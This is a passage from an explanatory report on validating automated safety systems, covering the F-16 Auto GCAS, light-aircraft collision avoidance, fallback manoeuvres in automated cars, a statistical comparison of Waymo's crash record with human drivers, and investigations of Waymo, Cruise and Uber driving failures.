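Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

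#### Why avoiding the collision comes third

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists three design principles in order of priority. The examples in the table come from Hobbs and colleagues.

| Priority | Principle | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | Do not activate during aerial refuelling or when a supporting subsystem has failed. Let the pilot interrupt a recovery. |
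| 2 | Do not impede | Do not activate during landing. Let the pilot reduce the protection or turn the system off. |
| 3 | Avoid collision | Roll level and pull up when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain plus a buffer. |

A collision-avoidance system can have good reason to put avoiding collisions last, because it protects only pilots who leave it on. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off. If one version prevented 98 percent of crashes while it was on, but annoyed pilots into switching it off for half of their flying, it would prevent about 49 percent overall. A less sensitive version that prevented 90 percent and stayed on all the time would save far more aircraft.

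The designers needed to define "too early", so in a 1995 study pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They also rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The engineers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a full recovery would still clear the ground. They did not count an activation within that time as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

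An aircraft descending at 150 metres per second loses only 225 metres of height in 1.5 seconds, and any errors in its position, the terrain map and the predicted pull-up have to fit within that distance.

#### What the tests and the service record show

The test team completed 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On the final flight, the aircraft flew low over Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada to check for false activations, which Wright-Patterson Air Force Base calls "nuisance fly-ups". The team could trigger recoveries on purpose, so it quickly gathered a lot of evidence about them. It gathered less evidence about false activations. Even if none had occurred in all 141 hours, the rule of three would support only a claim of fewer than one per 47 hours.

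Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots' experience is encouraging, but they had seen the system work many times, which most squadron pilots have not.

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

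The system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by December 2026, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, whom NEWSru.co.il quotes in a report on plans to fit it to Israeli F-16s. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives the same totals on its website. Each save is strong evidence that the system can work in a real emergency. But these totals come without a count of false activations or of crashes the system failed to prevent, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. If there had been three failures alongside the twelve saves, for example, the rate would be 80 percent. The often-quoted 98 percent is the share of past accidents that the designers expected the system to prevent.

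The US military trusts the system enough to extend its use. The F-35 received it in 2019, and the US Navy is to begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

### Ground collision avoidance in light aircraft

A light aircraft can't pull up as hard as a fighter. LeClair and colleagues note that certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g, so the aircraft needs more room to recover and the monitor has to act earlier. Weaker brakes had the same effect in the car example. Early flight tests suggest that having several escape routes, such as a climbing turn to either side, partly makes up for the weaker pull-up.

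In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested NASA's system for light aircraft in more than 60,000 simulated cases. The system prevented 98.45 percent of collisions. Many of the failures occurred close to stalling speed and in steep mountains.

The researchers then replayed 8,241 real flights by Cessna 172s near Los Angeles to see when the system would have taken over. It would have activated unnecessarily on 34 percent of them, mostly near runways. Across all the flights, it would have activated about twice per flight hour. An automatic climb during a landing could itself be dangerous, and few pilots would tolerate activations this frequent.

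The replay probably overstates the problem somewhat. The researchers used noisy position reports broadcast by aircraft and had to estimate other values, such as bank angle. Some reports wrongly placed an aircraft beside the runway or close to the ground. A few activations were also justified, as when a pilot practised emergency landings away from an airport.

The system already ignored threats inside a rectangle around each known runway. In one month's data, this reduced the share of flights with an activation from 60 to 34 percent. Larger rectangles would remove more false alarms but leave more area unprotected.

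LeClair and colleagues had better results with a different version of the software in a real aircraft, reporting few nuisance activations in 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. They classify a climb that begins too early as a nuisance if it needs no correction, and as unsafe if it creates a risk of collision where there was none. The developer has to meet a much stricter limit on how often unsafe activations happen.

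### When stopping is not safe

The Simplex guarantee assumes that the backup controller brings the system to a state where it can safely remain. For a car, engineers usually choose a standstill. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its fallback action might be to circle until the fuel runs low, or to land, as Garmin's Autoland does.

A stationary car is not always safe. A tunnel may have no hard shoulder, and a car that stops there may block fire engines and lose its radio link to anyone who could help. A car that stops in a live motorway lane may be hit by another vehicle. Pulling over after a collision can also cause harm. In 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi hit a pedestrian and then dragged her along the road as it pulled over.

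Regulations call an automated car's fallback action a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the state it ends in a minimal risk condition. In *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress that "minimal" means only the least risky state available at the time, which may still be unacceptable. They list nearly 30 reasons why a private automated car might stop, including a power failure, flash ice and passengers who interfere with the controls. Someone then has to decide whether the car should stay where it is, rejoin the traffic or "limp" to a better place.

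The right fallback action depends on the fault. Suppose a car has stopped in a motorway lane, where it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit each minute, and help is 20 minutes away, so the risk of staying there is about 2 percent. The car should move if driving slowly to the hard shoulder carries a risk of 0.5 percent, but stay if damaged steering raises that risk to 5 percent. These figures are invented, but a real car would need some estimate of both risks, and the fault that stopped it may also prevent it from making one.

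Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the causes, asking at each point what the car and a remote operator could do. In most cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or outside its design limits. The analysis came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people and assigned no probabilities, so it is useful for finding problems but can't show how common they are.

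One suggestion is that a car's operational design domain should perhaps exclude places where its fallback would leave it in an unacceptable position. On that reasoning, a car that drives well through a tunnel should still avoid it if it couldn't stop safely inside. This would make the fallback easier to validate but would close some useful routes to the car.

### What must be validated

To test whether an automated car detects when it is reaching its limits, engineers can cover a camera, cut a power supply or drive the car towards the edge of its operational design domain, then measure how soon it responds. They also need to count needless responses in ordinary driving, since each one may leave the car stopped in traffic.

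**Reaching the safer state.** Tests of a fallback action must include the fault that triggers it, because that fault may also weaken the fallback. If a fault halves a car's braking from 6 to 3 metres per second squared, its braking distance from 15 metres per second doubles from 18.75 to 37.5 metres. A monitor that still assumes full braking will act too late. Engineers must also judge whether the car stops in an acceptable place. If the car detects 99 percent of faults, completes 98 percent of the fallback manoeuvres that follow, and stops in an acceptable place after 95 percent of those, the fallback works for about 92 percent of faults.

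As with Auto GCAS, engineers can trigger the fallback on purpose instead of waiting for a rare emergency, but the results apply only to the kinds of faults and roads they tested.

If the backup releases control as soon as the car is back in the recoverable set, the decision-maker may repeat the same mistake, and the car may lurch between driving and braking. Designers can prevent this by making the backup keep control until a separate condition is met, such as a clear path or a person's approval. EU rules let a fully automated car leave its minimal risk condition once its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. The standard ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires a person to be involved.

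A remote operator may have little information, because most of it comes from the stranded car, whose sensors may be what failed. The operator may also have to make a difficult decision suddenly after hours of inactivity. Validation therefore has to include the operator, the radio link and the time needed to understand the scene. It also has to cover the move back into traffic, which may still be dangerous after the cause of the stop has gone. After a rainstorm, for example, pulling out from a hard shoulder into fast traffic may be riskier than waiting. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed requirements for this step in European, German, Swiss or American rules, which leaves manufacturers to work out the procedure themselves.

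## Service records compared with human operators

Once a fleet is in regular service, analysts can compare its crashes with those of human drivers. Driverless taxis offer the best data, because police records show how often people crash while doing the same job.

### Making the comparison fair

The human benchmark is the rate at which human drivers crash in the conditions where the fleet drives. Analysts multiply it by the fleet's mileage to find E, the number of crashes that human drivers would have had. They then divide the fleet's actual number, O, by the result:

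rate ratio = O / E

A ratio of 0.2 means 80 percent fewer crashes. Most of the work goes into E.

Crash rates vary greatly with location, so the human benchmark should reflect where the fleet drives. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre, which gives them a citywide rate of 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving in the centre needs a benchmark of 4.8. If the fleet has 4 crashes per million miles, its rate is 43 percent higher than the city average but 17 percent lower than that of people driving in the same places. Waymo (2025) introduced an adjustment of this kind for its own figures, which also leave out freeways.

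Reporting rules differ too. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, people fail to report about 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Until June 2025, companies running driverless cars had to report almost any contact. Waymo therefore concentrates on more serious crashes and raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones, counting 680 police-recorded crashes as 1,000. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

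Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes can reverse the result of a comparison. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the vehicle rate is the right benchmark. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would look about 30 percent worse than human drivers against the crash rate, but 24 percent better against the vehicle rate.

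If a taxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide without touching it, Waymo's comparison leaves out the crash, even if the taxi helped to cause it. The data on human drivers has the same gap, because police records also omit vehicles that were not touched.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's latest figures, announced on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had.

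There were few serious crashes. The unrounded reduction is 94.8 percent, so the expected number (E) is 55 / 0.948, or about 58, and the observed number (O) is about 3. Based on the rates for each city, one was probably in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

A count of three could easily have been one or six by chance. For rare, independent events, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each count. The fleet would have three or fewer crashes only 2.5 percent of the time if the true average over this distance were 8.8, and three or more only 2.5 percent of the time if it were 0.6, so the 95 percent interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Dividing by 58 gives a rate ratio between 0.01 and 0.15, or a reduction of 85 to 99 percent.

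The table applies the same rough method to other outcomes.

| Crashes with | Waymo's count | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An injury, involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
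| An injury, involving a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64–92% |

Three additional serious crashes would have lowered the largest reduction from 95 to 90 percent. The exact percentage is therefore sensitive to a few crashes, but the reduction would still be large.

The number of serious crashes has also been stable. An earlier Waymo release, with data through December 2025, implies about three, against 38 expected of human drivers. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports March 2026 figures that imply about three against 48. The fleet seems to have driven another 100 million miles without adding to the total. But Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case "unknown" if the report has not arrived, so the latest count could still rise.

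The intervals allow for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported injury crashes, the estimate for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024. The reduction would then be 74 percent, with 513 fewer crashes instead of 841. Waymo's announcement that at least 841 people avoided injuries is too definite for a number that depends so much on one estimate.

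### The Insurance Institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 crash records that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes on private property, incidents that were not crashes, and crashes in which a person was driving, which left 736 records.

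The researchers then read the written account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 percent. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The ratio of the two rates was 0.32, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.40, so Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile.

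The method depends on judgement, but it would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Counting only the 25 "yes" cases would have given a reduction of 88 percent. For Waymo to match human drivers, about 203 of the 372 driverless incidents in the sample, more than half, would have had to be crashes worth reporting. The researchers judged that 17 percent were.

Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent below it in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco and 3 percent above it in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

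Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the 1.27 used in the IIHS comparison by Teoh and colleagues. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the difference. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its taxis drive, while the IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Waymo's cars had a lower injury crash rate than either benchmark, but the IIHS comparison may therefore understate their advantage in San Francisco.

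### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant figure. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so the published totals imply at most three fatal crashes, unless there were others for which police reports are missing.

In the IIHS data, which give a rough benchmark, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about six per 271 million miles. Over 271 million miles, a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 0.25 percent chance of having no fatal crashes and a 15 percent chance of having three or fewer. A record of no fatal crashes would therefore be good evidence of fewer deaths, but a record of three would be weak evidence. The fleet has driven almost the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but not necessarily without a death, as the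 calculation requires.

Deaths have probably fallen along with serious injuries, since many of the same dangers cause both. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

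### Insurance claims and types of crash

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports or the company's own account. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) reports nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. The claim rates were 88 and 92 percent below the human rates, respectively. With only two bodily injury claims against about 25 expected, the uncertainty interval for that reduction is roughly 71 to 99 percent.

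Waymo's cars are newer than many human-driven cars, which could give them an unfair advantage, so the Swiss Re study also compared them only with cars from 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic emergency braking. Waymo (2024) reports reductions of 86 and 90 percent in that comparison. The study is less independent than the IIHS analysis because Waymo took part in it.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), also by Jang, compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have. This comparison doesn't require mileage data, so the study could include every company that reports to NHTSA. A language model sorted the written accounts into the categories used for human crashes. Crashes in which one car turns across another's path and single-vehicle crashes each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Their shares were between about a fifth and a little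 over half as large, depending on how serious a crash had to be for Jang to count it.

A smaller share does not prove a lower rate, because other crashes could have increased. Waymo's figures suggest the rate also fell. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, at 48 percent.

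The study also examines whether driverless cars cause rear-end crashes by braking needlessly. Jang found that for every 100 rear-end crashes in which the driverless car was in front, there were about 12 in which it was behind, while human drivers are equally often in either position. That could mean the cars rarely hit others, or that others hit them unusually often. Teoh and colleagues' results support the first explanation. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and other drivers ran into them 40 percent less often. The second figure is based on 13 crashes and narrowly misses statistical significance.

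### Empty cars

A car driven by a person always has someone in it who could be hurt, but a driverless taxi may be empty, such as when it is on its way to collect a passenger. Teoh and colleagues found that 48 percent of the Waymo cars in their sample were empty when they crashed.

Jang estimated how much empty cars affect the comparison of crash severity. Someone was injured in 65.6 percent of the crashes of human-driven cars and 28.1 percent of those of driverless cars, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the second figure to 43.8 percent and narrows the gap to 21.8 points, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference. This correction is approximate because cars with passengers may also take different routes at different times.

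The 42 percent applies to the share of crashes that cause an injury, not to how often the cars crash. If all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as crashes with passengers did in Jang's data, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, which is still 72 percent below the benchmark. Airbags in Waymo's cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82 percent.

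Empty driving also adds traffic. Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If the fleet drives two miles for each mile with a passenger, an 82 percent reduction per mile becomes a 64 percent reduction per passenger mile. The second figure is fairer for someone who gives up driving their own car, though human taxi drivers also travel empty between fares.

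### How far the objections go

Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's taxis travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The adjusted benchmark largely addresses this objection for the comparison itself, because it uses human crashes from the same areas. However, it can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages, and it doesn't show which route a car took within an area. A taxi that avoided difficult left turns would have fewer crashes, and the data would not distinguish this from skill at making them. The passengers would be safer either way, but the result would not apply to a car that had to make those turns. The comparison also provides no evidence about driving on freeways or in snow.

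Software changes are harder to account for. Waymo combines the miles from all its versions because dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so the average reflects recent software, but it could hide a bad release. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week. If a new version caused serious crashes at four times Waymo's average rate, there would be a 41 percent chance of seeing none in its first five weeks. Such a large change would show up much sooner in injury crashes, because the expected number in those five weeks would rise from about 13 to 54. A 20 percent increase would be hard to detect in either type of crash.

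The companies write the crash reports themselves and leave things out. Jang found that 18 percent of crashes in which an airbag deployed appeared too minor to report because the written account did not mention the airbag. In 26 crashes, the data on where the vehicles touched indicated that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. The language model's classification, based on the company's account, matched that finding in only seven.

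Waymo's main figures are less vulnerable to this because they rely mostly on separate entries for injuries and airbag deployments, and on police reports for serious injuries. Companies must report these crashes by law, though NHTSA took action against Cruise for not fully reporting the crash in which its taxi dragged a pedestrian. The insurance study helps because the claims come from injured people, who have a strong reason to file them.

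The least well-answered objection is that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars but could not calculate a rate for them. They recommend that companies report mileage every month, broken down by place and by whether a person was supervising. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

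Waymo's record cannot be used to judge the safety of systems whose records are missing. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, and showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested. It is not a commercial taxi service, but it is designed for the same level of automation as Waymo's cars.

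### Why the record could not justify the first deployment

None of this evidence existed when Waymo first carried passengers without a driver, and even the first million driverless miles gave only weak evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough for a police report in those miles, compared with about four at the human rate that Teoh and colleagues used. Cars no safer than human drivers would have had two or fewer such collisions about 23 percent of the time, and would have had an 81 percent chance of driving a million miles without a serious injury.

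A good outcome does not show that the decision to deploy was sound when the company made it. If a company launches a fleet after hardly any testing and the cars turn out to be safe, its passengers were lucky, and another company that did the same might kill people. Also, only fleets that do well enough to continue build up long records. Uber and Cruise stopped their programmes after serious crashes, before they had accumulated hundreds of millions of miles, so judging early deployment by Waymo alone leaves out the cases that went wrong.

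Waymo uses a safety case to decide before deployment whether a release is safe enough, and treats the crash record as a later check on that process. A good record makes the process more credible, especially if the company wrote down its expected crash rate beforehand. It is weaker support if the company has since changed the process.

### The next city and the next version

The record is much more useful for judging expansion to new cities. Waymo's rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and is at least 65 percent below the benchmark in all five areas. This consistency is a reason to expect a good result in a sixth city with similar roads and weather. It is a weaker reason in Denver, where in July 2026 Waymo was preparing to drive without a specialist on board, because none of the five areas gets much snow. The company was also testing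 its software on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, whose brakes and sensor positions may differ from those of the cars in the record.

Jang's study of insurance pricing tried to predict crash rates in new cities from their resemblance to existing ones. It used 648 crashes of any severity that Waymo had reported in four cities. The predictions were very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of 0.2 to 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. There is reason to distrust the central estimates, which were between 0.7 and 1.2, because the lowest rate in the four original cities was 2.9. Jang calculated that it would take about twelve cities to show whether the measure of resemblance improves the predictions.

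A fleet's record in a new city can show fairly quickly whether it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers there. Suppose those drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles, or 15 in 5 million miles. A fleet that was no safer would have less than a 4 percent chance of having eight or fewer over that distance. A fleet with Waymo's usual rate would have three or four. Serious injuries are rarer, so comparing them takes longer. At the overall benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, the fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to support a similar conclusion. The same calculations apply to a new version of the software.

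Even extensive local driving may not reveal a mistake that rarely causes an injury. Waymo's cars repeatedly mishandled school buses and work zones while their overall crash rate stayed far below human drivers'.

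## Investigations of wrong choices in service

Crash rates leave out wrong choices that happen to hurt nobody. Investigators study wrong choices one at a time, using video, vehicle logs and the company's own explanation, and compare what the car did with what a competent driver would have done. The best-documented cases involve Waymo's cars at school buses and closed freeway lanes in 2025 and 2026, a Cruise taxi in 2023 and an Uber test car in 2018.

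### Waymo and stopped school buses

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm. Drivers must stop and stay stopped until the signals end, because a child may step out from in front of the bus, where approaching drivers can't see them.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along the left side, passing close to students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

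Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events that October and found a cause, which the company describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

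In these cases the car perceived the bus well enough to stop for it. The errors were in reasoning, where the software wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus, and in selection, where it ranked courtesy to the bus above the duty to wait. The courtesy rule was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before. The rule and the new prediction software could each have passed separate tests, and the tests before the release evidently did not expose the problem with their combination.

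#### The November fix and what followed

Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule. It installed the new software between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation", which the recall report does not describe. In December it recalled 3,067 cars, all of which already had the fix. Waymo counted 12 police citations and no collisions related to the fault.

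Schools in Austin had documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars by 24 November, when Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it considered its fixes sufficient. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the schools placed only five of the violations after an assurance Waymo gave on 5 November, and some of the cars involved in those five may not have received Waymo's software update yet. Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, therefore wrongly dates all 19 after the update.

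Later violations are harder to excuse. Austin's count had reached 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one from 12 January. An empty Waymo car travelling in the opposite direction stopped for a bus that was loading children. It then sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

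A competent driver would have stayed put, but five human drivers also passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

The November fix could have worked as intended that morning, because it keeps the car stationary for a bus with active signals, and the remote agent had just told the car that the signals were not active. The proofs about aircraft software have the same weakness, since an agent with a false belief can obey every rule and still crash. To validate the fix, Waymo also had to test the remote agents, the view they get of the scene, and what the car does when their answer contradicts its cameras.

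#### The federal query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the filing, which refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and places "a majority" of them after 17 November 2025. The public version of the filing omits the total number of incidents. NHTSA will assess whether the recall fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not yet reached a finding.

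The fix may have reduced violations even if most of them came after it, because the later period is much longer. For example, if there were 40 violations in the eight weeks before the fix and 60 in the 35 or so school weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen from five to fewer than two. That improvement would still be inadequate for a fault that the company had declared fixed.

Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, as Wilson reports. The 12 citations in the recall report fell within about seven weeks, and at that rate Waymo would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks since March. Unless police have become less likely to issue citations, something has improved. But the improvement came months after the fix, so a later change may have caused it. A car can also pass a bus illegally without being cited.

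### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars entered freeway closures at speed on several dates in 2026. A competent driver who sees a closed ramp takes another route, and one who strays into a coned-off lane slows down and looks for a safe way out. The first two rows of the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the third from Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

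| Date and place | Entries | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Waymo paused freeway driving, recalled 3,871 cars and changed the software |
| 5 November, US 101 near Burlingame | 3 | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

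In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs, which is a failure of perception. In the May events, cars drove between the cones. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given higher priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause would be a failure to select the right action. Moving out of a lane to avoid a slow lorry is usually good driving, but not if there are workers in the next lane.

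Seven cars made the mistake on a single day, and five on another, as can happen when a whole fleet shares its software.

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Less than five months later, three cars entered an active closure on US 101. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that Waymo's driverless freeway driving was an "imminent hazard to public safety" and restricted its permits on 11 November. The DMV noted that the incidents had recurred despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

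Waymo then paused freeway service in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed a second recall over closed lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that 11 closed-lane events led to that recall and that the company had no final remedy. Waymo says none of the events led to a collision or an injury.

### Instructions from police officers

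The day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly across the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter reports that video shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. A competent driver would treat the patrol cars' movement as an order. The car may have missed the order or treated the patrol cars as slow traffic, but the public evidence does not show which.

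A separate recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. In one case, a car followed an officer's directions, something then briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the software update was completed on 6 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the defect as cars not staying stopped for hand signals. A person knows that an officer hidden by a passing van is still there and that the last instruction still applies. The car probably did not retain the instruction once the officer was out of view, although Waymo has not published the details.

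This may be another case of a car stopping correctly and then moving too soon, as at the school buses. Waymo's recall over flooded roads involved a different error. The company wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might detect a lane too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping.

### Cruise's pull-over in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

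The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the collision for the boards of Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The taxi had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact, to which its software responded by moving out of traffic. One camera captured the woman's legs, but the software was no longer tracking her. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

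The car chose to pull over because of an earlier perception failure. Clearing the lane is reasonable after a minor bump from another car, so tests with ordinary collisions would have supported the rule, but validation had not covered the case in which a person is under the car. The fallback also depended on one uncertain judgement about the direction of the impact, and the software allowed the car to move without evidence that the pedestrian was clear.

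Road trials were unlikely to reveal this. When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a trial would have to cover 30 million miles without such a collision to rule out even the higher rate with 95% confidence. A test team that anticipated the situation could have staged it with a dummy in an afternoon.

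### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A competent and attentive driver would have slowed for a person in the road. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed what the software did instead.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
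| 5.6 | Detected her for the first time and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Switched back to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and began to slow down |

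The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 28 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds at that speed. It could therefore have started braking about four seconds after it first detected her and still stopped in time.

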